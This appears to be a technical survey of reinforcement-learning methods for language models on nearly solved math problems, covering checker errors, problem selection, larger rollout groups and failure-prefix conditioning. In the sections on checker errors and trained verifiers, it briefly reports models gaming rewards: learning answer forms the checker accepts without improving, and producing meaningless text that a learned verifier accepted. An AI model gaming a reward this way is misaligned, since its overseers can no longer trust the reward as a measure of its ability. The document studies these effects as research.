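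The staged search also selects a somewhat different set of problems than the full census of 128 rollouts. A problem with an accuracy of 0.97 has a 39 percent chance of failing in the first 16 rollouts, in which case the search sets it aside as unsaturated. At an accuracy of 0.99, the search finds a failure after the first stage 58 percent of the time, while the full census finds one 72 percent of the time. A problem with an accuracy of 0.90 passes the first stage 19 percent of the time and then almost certainly fails soon afterward, so it is wrongly included as a saturated problem with a rare failure. The full census would wrongly include it only 5 percent of the time.

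Stopping at the first failure also gives a poor estimate of accuracy. A first failure on the 20th attempt is consistent with a failure rate of 5 percent, but a problem with a rate of 1 percent will often fail that early. A trainer who needs only one failure per problem can accept these limits, but one who wants to know how saturated the dataset is should run the full census, at least on a random sample of problems.

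### How often checkers reject correct answers

So far a failure has meant a rollout that the checker rejected. Some rejected answers are correct, and on a saturated problem these can outnumber the wrong ones.

Kim and colleagues marked answers with Math-Verify, an open-source checker from Hugging Face that parses and compares mathematical expressions. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested Math-Verify on answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a larger relative of the model that Kim and colleagues trained. They used GPT-4o as the reference judge after confirming that it agreed closely with human annotators. On MATH problems, 99.9 percent of the answers that Math-Verify accepted were correct, but it rejected 4.9 percent of correct answers. On Skywork-OR1, a harder dataset, it rejected 12.3 percent of correct answers. It also rejected a larger share of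 correct answers as the models got stronger.

The share of rejected answers that were actually correct is more useful here than the share of correct answers that the checker rejected. Huang and colleagues don't report the first share directly, but it can be estimated from one of their baselines, a verifier that randomly approved some of the answers Math-Verify had rejected. About 24 percent of the MATH answers it approved were correct. Since it chose at random, roughly a quarter of all the rejected MATH answers must have been correct. For DeepScaleR the figure was 7 percent.

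*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a higher share when a different checker, Prime Verifier, graded DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers to Big-Math problems. Of 226,000 answers that the checker rejected, two language models agreed that 38.5 percent were correct. Xu and colleagues reviewed 200 of those by hand and agreed with the models on 199. The most common causes of the wrong rejections were differences in wording between the answer and the reference, followed by formatting and notation.

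None of these studies looked specifically at saturated problems, so their averages can't be assumed to apply to them. If Math-Verify rejected 4.9 percent of correct answers on every problem, only about 12 of the 7,500 MATH problems would have had no recorded failures in 128 rollouts. Kim and colleagues found 2,455 such problems. The models and settings differ, but a gap that wide means marking errors must be concentrated on certain problems.

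Xin found such clustering directly in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026). Marking errors on rollouts from Qwen2.5-1.5B had a within-group correlation of 0.53, where 0 means errors are no more alike within a problem than between problems, and 1 means the checker misjudges either all of a group's answers or none. In *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies of such errors, Gupta and Joshi caution that differences in problem difficulty may explain part of this correlation.

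Checker errors cluster on particular problems, so fewer of them affect saturated problems. If a checker rejects the correct answer in every form, the problem's recorded accuracy is near zero and nobody will mistake it for a saturated one. The false failures on saturated problems come from cases where the model usually writes its answer in a form the checker accepts but occasionally uses one it rejects.

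Small formatting differences can make a verifier reject a correct answer. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote known correct answers in ways that preserved their meaning and ran them through four checkers, which accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of them. Math-Verify with its default settings accepted 79.9 percent, and whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93 percent of its errors. For example, adding a period after an accepted answer could make it fail. Models produce these variants less often than the test did, so the rates don't apply to training, but a stray period could appear in two rollouts out of 128.

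### Wrong reference answers

The reference answer can also be wrong. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) examines the effects of training models on incorrect references. Gupta and Joshi report that 16.4 percent of the model answers marked wrong in one such dataset were correct, because the reference was incomplete or the checker missed an equivalence.

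A wrong reference answer usually keeps a problem from looking saturated, because a capable model keeps giving the right answer and being marked wrong. But if the model has learned to reproduce the error, perhaps because it saw the problem in earlier training, the problem looks saturated. The rare recorded failures are then the correct answers, and training the model to avoid them would make it worse.

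Label errors could also explain the last few failures on a nearly solved dataset, which matters for Kim and colleagues' first premise. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) examined older benchmarks that researchers considered solved and found that label noise explained more than half of the models' failures on most of them. Genuine failures remained after the labels were cleaned up, which supports the premise but suggests that a raw count of failures overstates how many are genuine.

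### How a small error rate comes to dominate

Suppose a checker rejects 1 percent of correct answers and never accepts a wrong one. If a problem's recorded accuracy is 98 percent, its true accuracy is 0.98/0.99, or 98.99 percent. The model therefore answers incorrectly in 1.01 percent of rollouts, and the checker wrongly rejects another 0.99 percent. In 128 rollouts, a trainer would record 2.6 failures on average, and about half of them would be correct answers.

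In general, if the recorded accuracy is q and the checker rejects a share e of correct answers, the false share of the recorded failures is eq / ((1 − e)(1 − q)). It rises quickly as q approaches one:

| Recorded accuracy | e = 0.2% | e = 0.5% | e = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2% | 5% | 9% |
| 0.95 | 4% | 10% | 19% |
| 0.98 | 10% | 25% | 49% |
| 0.99 | 20% | 50% | 100% |

If a checker wrongly rejects 1 percent of correct answers, a problem with a recorded accuracy of 0.99 has no real failures. The saturated problems in the MATH census may have produced as few as 4 recorded failures per thousand rollouts, in which case a checker that wrongly rejected one correct answer in 270 could account for all of them. At the top of the possible range, the checker would have to wrongly reject about one in 40.

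Checkers also accept some wrong answers, which hides failures. If one in a thousand accepted answers is wrong, as Huang and colleagues found for Math-Verify on MATH, a problem with a recorded accuracy of 0.999 could have as many hidden failures as recorded ones. One checker that Xin tested has a more systematic flaw. It allows a relative error of 0.01 percent, so when the correct value was 10,000 or more, it accepted every answer that was off by one, such as 10,001 for 10,000.

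### What false failures do to training

A false failure gets the same strongly negative advantage as a real one, so the update makes a correct answer less likely. The harm depends on whether the errors are random. If the checker rejects correct answers at random, the rejected answers are typical of correct answers, and over many groups the updates against them are offset by updates in favor of the correct answers it accepts. In Gupta and Joshi's analysis, the errors multiply the average update by one minus the sum of the false rejection and false acceptance rates. With false rejections at 1 percent and no false acceptances, the average update shrinks by only 1 percent. This is exact for Dr. GRPO's advantages, while GRPO's division by the standard deviation adds another factor.

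The 1 percent is an average over many groups, so it doesn't contradict the worked example, where half of the failures were false. A saturated problem produces few mixed groups, and if the only failure in half of them is false, the updates from those groups are noise that has little chance to cancel. The risk is greater for a method that stores one failure per problem and builds further training on it, since that failure may be false and the method may have no other for that problem.

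Errors that depend on an answer's form don't cancel at all. The model can avoid them by changing how it writes, and Gupta and Joshi cite models that learned to do this, for example by putting answers in the box that Math-Verify looks for. On a saturated problem, learning which forms the checker accepts may be the easiest way to raise the recorded accuracy. The training reward would then rise without the model getting better at mathematics.

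Existing experiments on noisy rewards don't settle how serious this is. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0 percent on a MATH benchmark with the rewards reversed on 40 percent of the questions, compared with 75.9 percent with clean rewards. But Zhu and Kang found no safe level of noise, with accuracy falling steadily as the share of wrong references increased. Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two results by pointing out that Zhu and Kang took their wrong references from the model's own mistakes, which makes the errors systematic. The Qwen model started at 4.8 percent on the MATH benchmark, so it had many more real mistakes to learn from than a model training on saturated problems has.

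### Answers cut off by the length limit

Trainers cap the length of each rollout, and an answer that reaches the cap before giving a result normally gets a reward of 0, even if it would have been correct with more tokens. Kim and colleagues set the cap at 8,000 tokens and excluded any problem whose only failure reached it, because they couldn't tell whether the answer would have been right. This affected very few problems, since a model seldom needs thousands of tokens for a problem it almost always solves.

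The token limit used in the census should match the one under which the finished model will be evaluated or used. Kim and colleagues evaluated their models with up to 32,000 tokens, so an answer cut off at 8,000 could well have succeeded in the evaluation. If the finished model will have to work within 8,000 tokens, running over is a real failure and worth training against. A simple test is to let the model continue the truncated answer under a higher limit and check its final answer.

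A trainer can penalize truncated answers or leave them out of the update. Gupta and Joshi report that penalizing them acts like noise in the reward, and that leaving them out helps when the length limit is short but not when it is long.

### Checking the recorded failures

Failures on saturated problems take many rollouts to find, but their small number makes them easy to check. In the MATH census, the saturated problems produced at most 15,029 recorded failures, under 2 percent of the 960,000 rollouts. A trainer can read a random sample by hand to estimate what share are false and have a stronger judge mark the rest.

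Xu and colleagues required two language models to agree before overturning a rejection, which suits this purpose because it rarely clears a genuine mistake. Huang and colleagues tested single models in the same role. When the best of them, a small model trained for verification, rechecked the MATH answers that Math-Verify had rejected, the share of correct answers accepted rose from 95.1 to 99.6 percent. About 6 percent of the answers the model cleared were wrong, so a trainer would lose a few real failures along with the false ones.

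Huang and colleagues also found that when some trained verifiers supplied the reward during training, the policy learned to produce meaningless text that they accepted. Re-marking a stored set of failures once avoids this problem because the policy cannot adapt to the judge.

More accurate marking will make a dataset look more saturated. When Xu and colleagues re-marked the rollouts from a training run, the share of all-correct groups rose because some groups that had seemed mixed contained only correct answers. A trainer who fixes a checker and then sees fewer mixed groups on easy problems has lost only false failures, and should recount which of those problems are saturated before deciding what to do with them.

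## Choosing between dropping saturated problems, replacing them and sampling more

Once a trainer knows which problems are saturated, the simplest responses are to drop them, replace them with harder ones, or sample them more. All three leave the reward unchanged and let the model write every answer from the beginning. Dropping only makes sense if enough other problems remain, replacing requires a supply of new ones, and sampling more mostly requires compute.

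### Discarding unanimous groups

The best-known way to drop problems is dynamic sampling, which comes from a 2025 variant of GRPO called DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization). Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Sample groups for more problems than the training batch needs.
2. Discard every group in which all rollouts received the same reward.
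3. Repeat until mixed groups fill the batch.

Every group in the batch then contributes to the update, but the trainer still has to generate the groups it discards. If a share m of all groups is mixed, the trainer generates 1/m groups on average to fill each place in the batch. In the run by Ellison and colleagues, where 45.8 percent of groups were mixed, it would have generated 2.2 groups per place. If every problem had an accuracy of 0.99, getting one mixed group of 16 would take 108 rollouts on average, and at 0.999 it would take about 1,000.

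Redrawing groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong takes more sampling as the model masters more problems. DAPO's developers logged the share of problems on which every sampled answer was correct, and it climbed before leveling off below one. Bay and Yearick reproduce the shape of that curve by averaging p³² over the Big-Math problems as the model's accuracy p on each problem rises. They attribute the plateau to problems that the model keeps getting right only some of the time. Their curve fits the logged one well (R² = 0.92), but a generic saturating curve fits even better (0.98), so the match is weak evidence for their explanation. In their simulation of 6,000 problems, the share of unanimous groups rose toward one, and redrawing those groups took 3.5 times as much sampling. With redrawing, the problems that started out hardest improved faster than under GRPO or Dr. GRPO.

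Without the extra sampling, discarding groups mainly saves update time. In *Train Less, Learn More*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) gave DAPO and ordinary GRPO the same number of rollouts on a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. DAPO used 25 percent less compute per step, and the two methods reached almost the same average accuracy (34.05 and 34.01 percent).

Dynamic sampling suits a trainer who has a large, varied dataset and no difficulty measurements. It relies on the current model's results, so a problem that the model starts failing again returns to the batch automatically.

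### Predicting which problems to skip

A trainer can avoid generating unanimous groups by predicting which problems will produce them. One method, GRESO, skips a problem with a probability that grows with the number of unanimous groups the problem has produced in a row. This requires each problem to come up several times, which doesn't happen in short runs on large datasets. In Koyluoglu's 250-step runs, each problem came up an average of 0.03 to 0.21 times.

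Koyluoglu's study, from November 2026, pools problems of similar difficulty instead. Before training, the model attempts every problem eight times, and the trainer sorts the problems into nine bins by the number of correct answers. For each bin, the trainer estimates the standard deviation of rewards within a group and tracks how uncertain that estimate is. To fill each place in the batch, it draws a random value from each bin's estimate and takes a problem from the bin with the highest draw. This method, called Thompson sampling, is a standard way to favor the option that looks best while still testing uncertain ones. The trainer uses the new rollouts to refine the estimates for the bins it sampled and slowly raises the uncertainty of the others, so it eventually tries those bins again.

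Koyluoglu compared several selection methods on Qwen3-1.7B, with eight problems per step and eight rollouts per problem. The untrained model scored 37.5 percent on the held-out problems.

| Selection method | Held-out accuracy | Rollouts generated in 250 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 40.2% | 16,000 |
| Removing problems with 0 or 8 correct answers before training | 41.2% | 16,000 |
| Thompson sampling | 42.3% | 16,000 |
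| DAPO | 42.5% | 34,280 |

DAPO needed 2.14 times as many rollouts as Thompson sampling to reach about the same accuracy. But the table leaves out the 303,760 rollouts used to sort the problems into bins. Thompson sampling saves 18,280 rollouts per run compared with DAPO, so it takes 17 runs of this length to make up for the sorting. Koyluoglu points out that every run on the same problems can share the measurement. For a single short run, dynamic sampling needs far fewer rollouts in total. Removing problems once before training requires the same measurement and recovers about half of the gain.

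The comparison also depends on how a trainer divides each step's rollouts among problems. With 128 rollouts per step, uniform sampling did best with four problems and 32 rollouts each (41.6 percent) and worst with 32 problems and four rollouts each (40.9 percent). Thompson sampling did best with 32 problems and four rollouts each (42.9 percent). Uniform sampling needs large groups to include both successes and failures, while well-chosen problems often produce both in only four rollouts, which leaves room for more problems.

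The best learning rate (the size of each update step) also differed. With eight problems and eight rollouts, the best rate for Thompson sampling was eight times the best rate for uniform sampling. When Koyluoglu tuned each method separately, Thompson sampling's average advantage across the ten configurations was 0.64 points. In the configurations where both methods ran at a shared rate, the advantage was 0.26 points at one rate and 1.31 at another. Testing one configuration at one learning rate can therefore make either method look better than it is.

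Removing more unanimous groups didn't reliably raise accuracy. Across the ten configurations, the share of unanimous groups that Thompson sampling removed had essentially no correlation with its accuracy gain, though with so few configurations the 95 percent interval is −0.63 to +0.63. How much difficulty varied within a step predicted the gain much better, with a correlation of 0.88. But when Koyluoglu increased that variation directly, accuracy improved by much less than the correlation implied, so the variation may not be the cause.

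These results come from two runs per setting, and training updated only a LoRA adapter, a small add-on to the model's weights. Doubling the adapter's rank, which lets it make more complex changes, reduced the advantage over uniform sampling from 2.01 to 0.48 points.

The bins also go out of date, because a problem stays in its original bin after the model has learned it. Over 1,000 steps, the share of unanimous groups under Thompson sampling rose from 10.7 to 14.2 percent. That is still low, but a trainer using this method on a long run should measure the problems again periodically.

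### Giving some problems more rollouts than others

Zhang and colleagues keep every problem but vary the number of rollouts. Their method, Adaptive Efficient Rollout Optimization (AERO), budgets an average of 16 rollouts per problem and starts with eight. If all eight are wrong, the trainer samples two more at a time until one is correct or the shared budget runs out. If one to three are correct, it updates on the correct rollouts and an equal number of incorrect ones.

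For all-correct groups, AERO changes the baseline instead of sampling more rollouts. It replaces the observed success rate k/n, where k of n rollouts are correct, with (k + 1)/(n + 2). If all eight rollouts in a group are correct, the baseline is 0.9 and each reward is 0.1 above it. The group then produces an update, but the update contains no information about mistakes and, as with REINFORCE without a baseline, is mostly noise.

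AERO used about 48 percent less total compute than GRPO. Zhang and colleagues held the generation budget fixed, so the saving came from updating on an average of 4.6 rollouts per problem instead of 16. Average accuracy on the 1.5-billion-parameter model was 34.5 percent, compared with 34.0 for GRPO, a difference small enough to be chance. The method is useful when many groups are all wrong. On a saturated dataset, a trainer would need the reverse rule, adding rollouts to each all-correct group until a rollout fails. At an accuracy of 0.99, the first failure takes 100 rollouts on average.

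### Problems that get harder as the model improves

Developers can replace saturated problems by buying or writing harder ones, or by using a program that generates problems at any difficulty. Zeng and colleagues built 400 such programs, which they call verifiable environments, that both generate problems and check the answers. A sorting environment, for example, makes its problems harder by using longer lists. Some environments use tasks such as Sudoku, whose answers are much easier to check than to find, so they don't need to be able to solve the problems they generate.

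Training in each environment starts at the lowest difficulty level. The trainer draws problems from a window of levels and tracks the model's accuracy at the highest one. Once there are enough rollouts at that level and at least 90 percent are correct, the trainer adds a harder level. After the window reaches its maximum width, each new level replaces the easiest one. At an accuracy of 0.9, about 81 percent of groups of 16 still contain both correct and incorrect answers, so the trainer introduces harder problems well before the current ones stop producing a signal.

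Zeng and colleagues tested the method on ProRL-1.5B-v2, a model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU hours of training. Training in the 400 environments raised its average score on six benchmarks by 3.37 points. Continuing the original training raised it by 0.49 points and used more than three times as much compute. The new training changed the kinds of problems as well as their difficulty, so it's unclear from this result how much the adjustable difficulty contributed. In a more controlled comparison within the same environment, adjustable difficulty kept the highest share of mixed groups and gave better accuracy than fixed difficulty. With fixed ranges, either the problems saturated early or the model learned slowly.

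Adjustable environments mainly required engineering work, since people had to design them by hand. Collecting problems is also expensive. Zeng and colleagues say that building DeepMath-103K, a large mathematics dataset, cost about $138,000 and took about 127,000 GPU hours. For a model with no earlier reinforcement learning for reasoning, training on their environments beat training on that dataset by about two points under the same setup. Adjustable environments work best for tasks with a natural measure of difficulty and a reliable checking program. They are harder to build for work such as legal analysis, where a program can't generate good problems or check the answers.

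### Fresh problems while they last

While medium-difficulty problems are available, they are usually a better choice than saturated ones. With groups of 16, the expected GRPO factor is 13 times as large at an accuracy of 0.5 as at 0.99. Kim and colleagues used 2,147 medium-difficulty problems as the comparison for their own remedy.

Training on medium problems can also remove leftover failures on easier ones. In Koyluoglu's runs, Thompson sampling drew mostly on problems that the untrained model had solved three to five times out of eight. On average, these runs made 21 of the 500 held-out problems newly reliable, compared with 16 under uniform sampling. A problem counted as newly reliable if the trained model solved it in all 16 attempts and the untrained model hadn't. The untrained model had already solved most of the newly reliable problems 12 to 15 times out of 16. Dropping nearly mastered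 problems therefore doesn't necessarily stop the model from becoming reliable at them.

The objection is that medium problems become scarce as models improve. Under uniform sampling, Koyluoglu's larger model, Qwen3-4B, answered correctly in 54 percent of rollouts, compared with 39 percent for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Choosing problems carefully also helped the larger model less, adding 0.69 points after 250 steps compared with 1.59 for the smaller model at the same learning rate. The larger model had only one run per method, but the result fits the expectation that a stronger model gains less from careful selection within a fixed set of problems.

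Adding problems doesn't guarantee a useful signal either. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tried to make a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model refuse harmful requests more consistently. An automated judge initially rated 15.4 percent of its responses to held-out harmful requests as unsafe. Exploratory GRPO runs with 30 to 800 training prompts brought no substantial improvement, and a run with 1,000 prompts ended at 15.2 percent, a difference within the margin of error. Evolution strategies reached 9.9 percent with only 30 prompts. This method makes many slightly altered copies of the model, scores each copy, and moves the weights toward the ones that score best.

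Unanimous groups could explain why GRPO failed. The model already responded safely most of the time, and an instruction to refuse harmful requests during training would make unsafe responses rarer still. GRPO also sampled only eight responses per prompt. But the reward was graded, so groups of safe responses could still differ in score. GRPO also generated only 19,200 responses in training, compared with 90,000 for the evolution method. Latif and colleagues caution that they can't attribute the difference in results to the training method because the data and budgets weren't matched.

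### Hundreds of rollouts per problem

When better problems aren't available, a trainer can sample more rollouts for each existing one. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps of an earlier recipe, ProRL. They raised the number of rollouts per problem from 16 to 512 and compared the result with continued ProRL training.

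| Additional training | Rollouts per problem | Hours | Rollouts generated | Mathematics | Code | Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| ProRL, 535 steps | 16 | 133.8 | 10.4 million | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| BroRL, 134 steps | 512 | 122.8 | 14.1 million | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| BroRL, 191 steps | 512 | 173.8 | 20.0 million | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

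BroRL gave higher scores in less time, although it generated more rollouts. Sampling many answers to the same problem uses the hardware more efficiently, and generation speed rose from 36.5 to 72.4 rollouts per second. The longest run still took about 11,000 GPU hours on 64 processors, for gains of 1.3 to 2.2 points.

With 32 times as many rollouts per problem, the share of rollouts that survived dynamic sampling rose from 41 to 62 percent, so more than a third still belonged to unanimous groups. This is roughly what we would expect from the failure counts for different budgets, since a problem with an accuracy of 0.999 has a 60 percent chance of producing no failures in 512 rollouts. Problems that the model never solves would have the same effect, and we can't tell the two apart from the overall share.

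The experiment's design leaves some doubt about why BroRL worked. Liu and colleagues also cut the number of problems per step from 512 to 128 and raised the learning rate to suit the larger batch. They tested no group sizes between 16 and 512, so a group of 64 might have brought most of the benefit. Across more than 10,000 pooled benchmark problems, at equal compute, BroRL's advantage was statistically clear but only 0.33 percentage points.

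The paper's own explanation concerns correct answers the model didn't sample, rather than rare failures. An update also changes the probabilities of unsampled answers, and it can make the correct ones less likely. Larger groups leave fewer answers unsampled, which reduces this effect. The proof covers a single update to a simplified model that chooses one token, and the experiments on real models don't test the mechanism separately.

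Larger groups don't produce more failures per rollout on a saturated problem, so sampling more makes the most sense when the hardware has spare capacity and the alternative is to continue a stalled run.

### Training on a single example

One experiment seems to contradict the idea that models stop learning from saturated problems. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single short algebra problem about wind pressure on a sail. Training accuracy approached 100 percent before step 100, but average accuracy on six benchmarks rose by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. With a different problem, average benchmark accuracy rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000.

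The model saw the problem far more often than it would in an ordinary run. Each step used 128 copies of the problem with eight rollouts per copy, for a total of 1,024 rollouts. At an accuracy of 0.99, about ten rollouts fail per step, spread over roughly ten groups. At 0.999, about one still fails per step. Training accuracy can therefore look perfect on a chart while mixed groups keep producing updates.

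Wang and colleagues also added a small entropy bonus, with a coefficient of 0.001, to keep the answers varied. Without it, benchmark accuracy improved little after step 150, around the time training accuracy leveled off. The bonus raised the average by 2.3 points, and increasing the sampling temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 added another 0.8.

Leftover failures could explain this pattern, because more varied answers include more mistakes. But the bonus can also improve the model without rewards. When Wang and colleagues trained with the bonus alone for 20 steps, accuracy on MATH500 rose from 36.0 to 63.4 percent. Their comparisons show that the reward-driven update accounts for most of the total gain, but not how much of the gain after saturation came from the remaining mixed groups. A direct test would be to remove those groups once training accuracy levels off, keep the bonus, and check whether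 benchmark scores still improve.

The problem also wasn't saturated when training began. Its reference answer is 12.8, although the correct value is closer to 12.7. The untrained model answered 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8 percent of 128 attempts and 12.8 in only 6.3 percent. It could already solve the problem but had to learn to give the answer the checker accepted, and some answers later marked wrong may have been more accurate than the reference. The inaccurate reference did little harm here, since MATH500 accuracy reached 74.8 percent with 12.8 as the reference and 73.4 percent with 12.7.

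Part of the improvement comes from learning to format answers properly, which matters less for a model that already does so. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the model that Kim and colleagues used, gained 6.9 points on average from the same single example and 10.5 points from sixteen examples. One-example training shows that a problem can remain useful after its training accuracy looks perfect, but the further gain took a lot of sampling, about 1.5 million rollouts for the 3.4 points after step 100.

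### Comparing the options by mixed groups per million tokens

A trainer can compare problems by how many mixed groups they are expected to yield for the same amount of generated text:

mixed groups per million tokens = 1,000,000 × (1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G) / (G × L)

Here p is the rollout accuracy, G is the group size, and L is the average number of tokens per rollout. The rule is to use tokens on the problems with the highest yield, and to drop a saturated problem when the same tokens would produce more mixed groups on other problems. The comparison should also include the effort of finding or writing new problems.

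Comparing options by mixed groups per thousand rollouts requires the same group size, because a mixed group counts once whether it contains one failure or fifty. BroRL produced about 1.2 mixed groups per thousand rollouts and ProRL about 26, yet BroRL did better. Koyluoglu's results are also a reason not to rely on small differences in this rate, since removing more unanimous groups didn't reliably raise accuracy.

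Suppose a trainer uses groups of 16, and answers to its saturated problems average 1,000 tokens. New problems with an accuracy of 0.5 need 4,000 tokens per answer. The trainer screens each candidate problem with 16 rollouts of that length, then trains on each suitable one ten times. The last column is the number of mixed groups times their average GRPO factor, which accounts for the smaller updates from saturated problems.

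| Option | Mixed groups per million tokens | Total GRPO factor per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated problem, accuracy 0.99 | 9.3 | 2.3 |
| Saturated problem, accuracy 0.999 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| New problem, no screening needed | 15.6 | 7.6 |
| New problem, 1 candidate in 10 suitable | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| New problem, 1 candidate in 25 suitable | 4.5 | 2.2 |

If suitable new problems are already available, they are a better choice than the saturated ones. If only one candidate in ten is suitable, saturated problems with a pass rate of 0.99 yield slightly more mixed groups, but the new problems provide more total signal. If only one in 25 is suitable, the total signal is about equal, and the trainer might as well keep the problems at 0.99. The problems at 0.999 are worth dropping in every case shown here, unless the trainer can find their failures with less compute than sampling whole answers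 requires.

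## Starting new answers from the beginnings of failed ones

Finding a failure on a saturated problem takes many rollouts, and ordinary training uses that failure for only an update or two before discarding it. Kim and colleagues propose reusing it through failure-prefix conditioning, in which the trainer keeps the beginning of the failed answer and has the model finish it many times. Because that beginning already leads toward a wrong answer, the model fails much more often than when it starts from the question.

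### Turning one failure into a training problem

The procedure has five steps:

1. Sample answers to a saturated problem until one is wrong.
2. Cut the wrong answer at 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90 percent of its length, which gives nine openings, or failure prefixes.
3. Sample 32 continuations from each opening and count how many reach the correct answer.
4. Keep the opening whose accuracy is closest to 50 percent.
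5. Train on the problem with that opening attached, using groups of 16 continuations and the usual reward for a correct final answer.

The trainer places the opening of a failed answer right after the marker that begins the model's reasoning, so the model continues it as if it had written the opening itself. Because the opening counts as part of the prompt, the update acts on the tokens the model writes after it and doesn't directly make the wrong opening less likely.

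Lowering accuracy from 0.95 to 0.5 raises the average number of failures in a group of 16 rollouts from 0.8 to eight. Almost every group then contains both correct and incorrect answers, compared with 56 percent before, and the expected Dr. GRPO factor rises from 0.045 to 0.234. For a problem that starts at an accuracy of 0.99, the same drop to 0.5 raises the number of failures fiftyfold and the factor about 25-fold.

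A version that uses less compute skips steps 3 and 4 and keeps the first half of every failed answer. This avoids 288 continuations per problem, but the accuracy from the halfway point varies between problems. The variation does little harm because p(1 − p) is fairly flat around its peak. It is at 91 percent of its maximum when the accuracy is 0.35 or 0.65, and at 75 percent when the accuracy is 0.25 or 0.75. The full procedure isn't exact either, since estimating an accuracy near 0.5 from 32 continuations gives a standard error of about nine points. In the January version of their paper, Kim and colleagues aimed for accuracies of 25, 50 and 75 percent and got average benchmark scores of 43.3, 43.4 and 43.1.

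The accuracy of continuations doesn't always fall smoothly from one point in a failed answer to the next. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) took failed answers by Qwen3-4B to problems from AIME 2026, a difficult high-school competition, and sampled 16 continuations from each of ten evenly spaced points. In the plotted examples, the model usually recovered from the early points, then its success rate dropped sharply and stayed low. If the drop happens between two cuts, one opening may have an accuracy of 90 percent and the next 10 percent, with no opening of intermediate accuracy to train on.

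The position of the cut also affects what the model practices. If the cut comes before the decisive mistake, the "failure prefix" may contain no error, and the model can still avoid the mistake. With a later cut, it has to recognize and correct the mistake to reach the right answer.

Measuring accuracy at several cuts also helps a trainer find correct answers that the checker rejected. If the checker rejected a correct answer because of a stray period at the end, continuations from that answer's openings will mostly pass, and accuracy will stay high at every cut. The trainer can then drop such cases. With a fixed cut, the trainer can find them only by watching for openings whose groups are nearly always all-correct.

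### Why practice from a rare opening barely changes the original problem

More failures per group don't by themselves make the model more reliable on the original problem. For any chosen opening length, the problem's failure rate is

1 − p = Σ P(z) × F(z)

where the sum runs over every possible opening z of that length, P(z) is the probability that the model begins its answer with z, and F(z) is the probability that it fails from there. Ordinary training can lower the failure rate by making bad openings rarer or by making the model more likely to recover from them. Training from a failure prefix acts directly only on F(z), and only for the one opening in the prompt.

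The model is extremely unlikely to generate any particular long opening. If it gives each token in a 900-token opening a probability of 95 percent, the whole opening has a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. Learning to recover from that opening every time would therefore have practically no effect on how often the model fails the problem.

Even on the problem it came from, the practice can help only if it carries over to other openings that contain the same mistake in different words. Suppose a model fails a problem 3 percent of the time. It makes a particular early mistake in 2 percent of its answers and fails in half of those. If practice from one wording of the mistake taught the model to recover from every wording, its failure rate would drop from 3 to 2 percent.

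Learning to recover from bad openings also can't improve accuracy much on a saturated problem. At an accuracy of 0.97, at most 6 percent of the model's answers can begin with openings from which it fails at least half the time, since a larger share would push the failure rate above 3 percent. Recovery could help much more on a competition problem that the model usually fails, because most of its attempts reach bad states. The value of failure prefixes must therefore come mainly from transfer to other openings and other problems.

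Kim and colleagues argue that the method creates no mismatch between training and use, because ordinary answers also pass through misleading intermediate states. This is a reasonable claim about which states occur, provided that the openings resemble what the model would write. But the formula shows that the method weights those states very differently from ordinary sampling. A state that the model would reach once in a thousand answers can become the starting point of every rollout in a group.

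Their recounts don't show whether the model became more reliable on the original problems. The number of MATH problems with rare failures hardly changed after training, but these may not be the same problems as before. In the January version, the trained model got 440 of 1,000 saturated problems right in all 128 new attempts. Training may not explain this result, because Kim and colleagues had chosen problems with exactly 31 correct answers in 32 attempts. In the earlier worked example of such a selection, about 48 percent of the problems would be answered correctly in all 128 attempts without any training.

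### What training on the openings achieved

In the May 2026 experiment, Kim and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and the 2,147 saturated MATH problems with recorded failures. They took one failed answer per problem, chose its best opening and trained with Dr. GRPO. For comparison, they also trained on several other sets of problems, including 2,147 of medium difficulty. The scores below are averages over MATH500 and four sets of competition problems (AMC12, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025), with 32 answers per question.

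| Training problems | Average score | Gain over the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6 | – |
| All of MATH | 40.9 | 0.3 |
| Saturated problems, from the question | 40.7 | 0.1 |
| Medium-difficulty problems | 44.0 | 3.4 |
| Failure prefixes, accuracy nearest 50% | 44.5 | 3.9 |
| Failure prefixes, cut at half length | 44.3 | 3.7 |
| Failure prefixes mixed with unsaturated problems | 42.3 | 1.7 |

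The model learned almost nothing from the saturated problems when it started from the question, but about as much as it learned from medium problems when it started from the openings of failed answers. Training on these failure prefixes raised the score on every benchmark, by 7.4 points on AMC12, 4.7 on AIME 2024, 3.1 on both MATH500 and AIME 2025, and 1.2 on HMMT 2025. The model solves the problems behind the prefixes more than 94 percent of the time on average, so the gains on competition problems are evidence of the transfer that the method depends on.

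Kim and colleagues report no repeated training runs. Sampling 32 answers per question reduces the random variation in evaluating a finished model, but not in training it. Sampling still adds a standard error of at most about half a point to the average, so the differences between 44.0, 44.3 and 44.5 don't establish a ranking. The gain over training from the question is much larger than half a point, and it appeared in several separate runs with different cuts and targets, so a single lucky run is unlikely to explain it.

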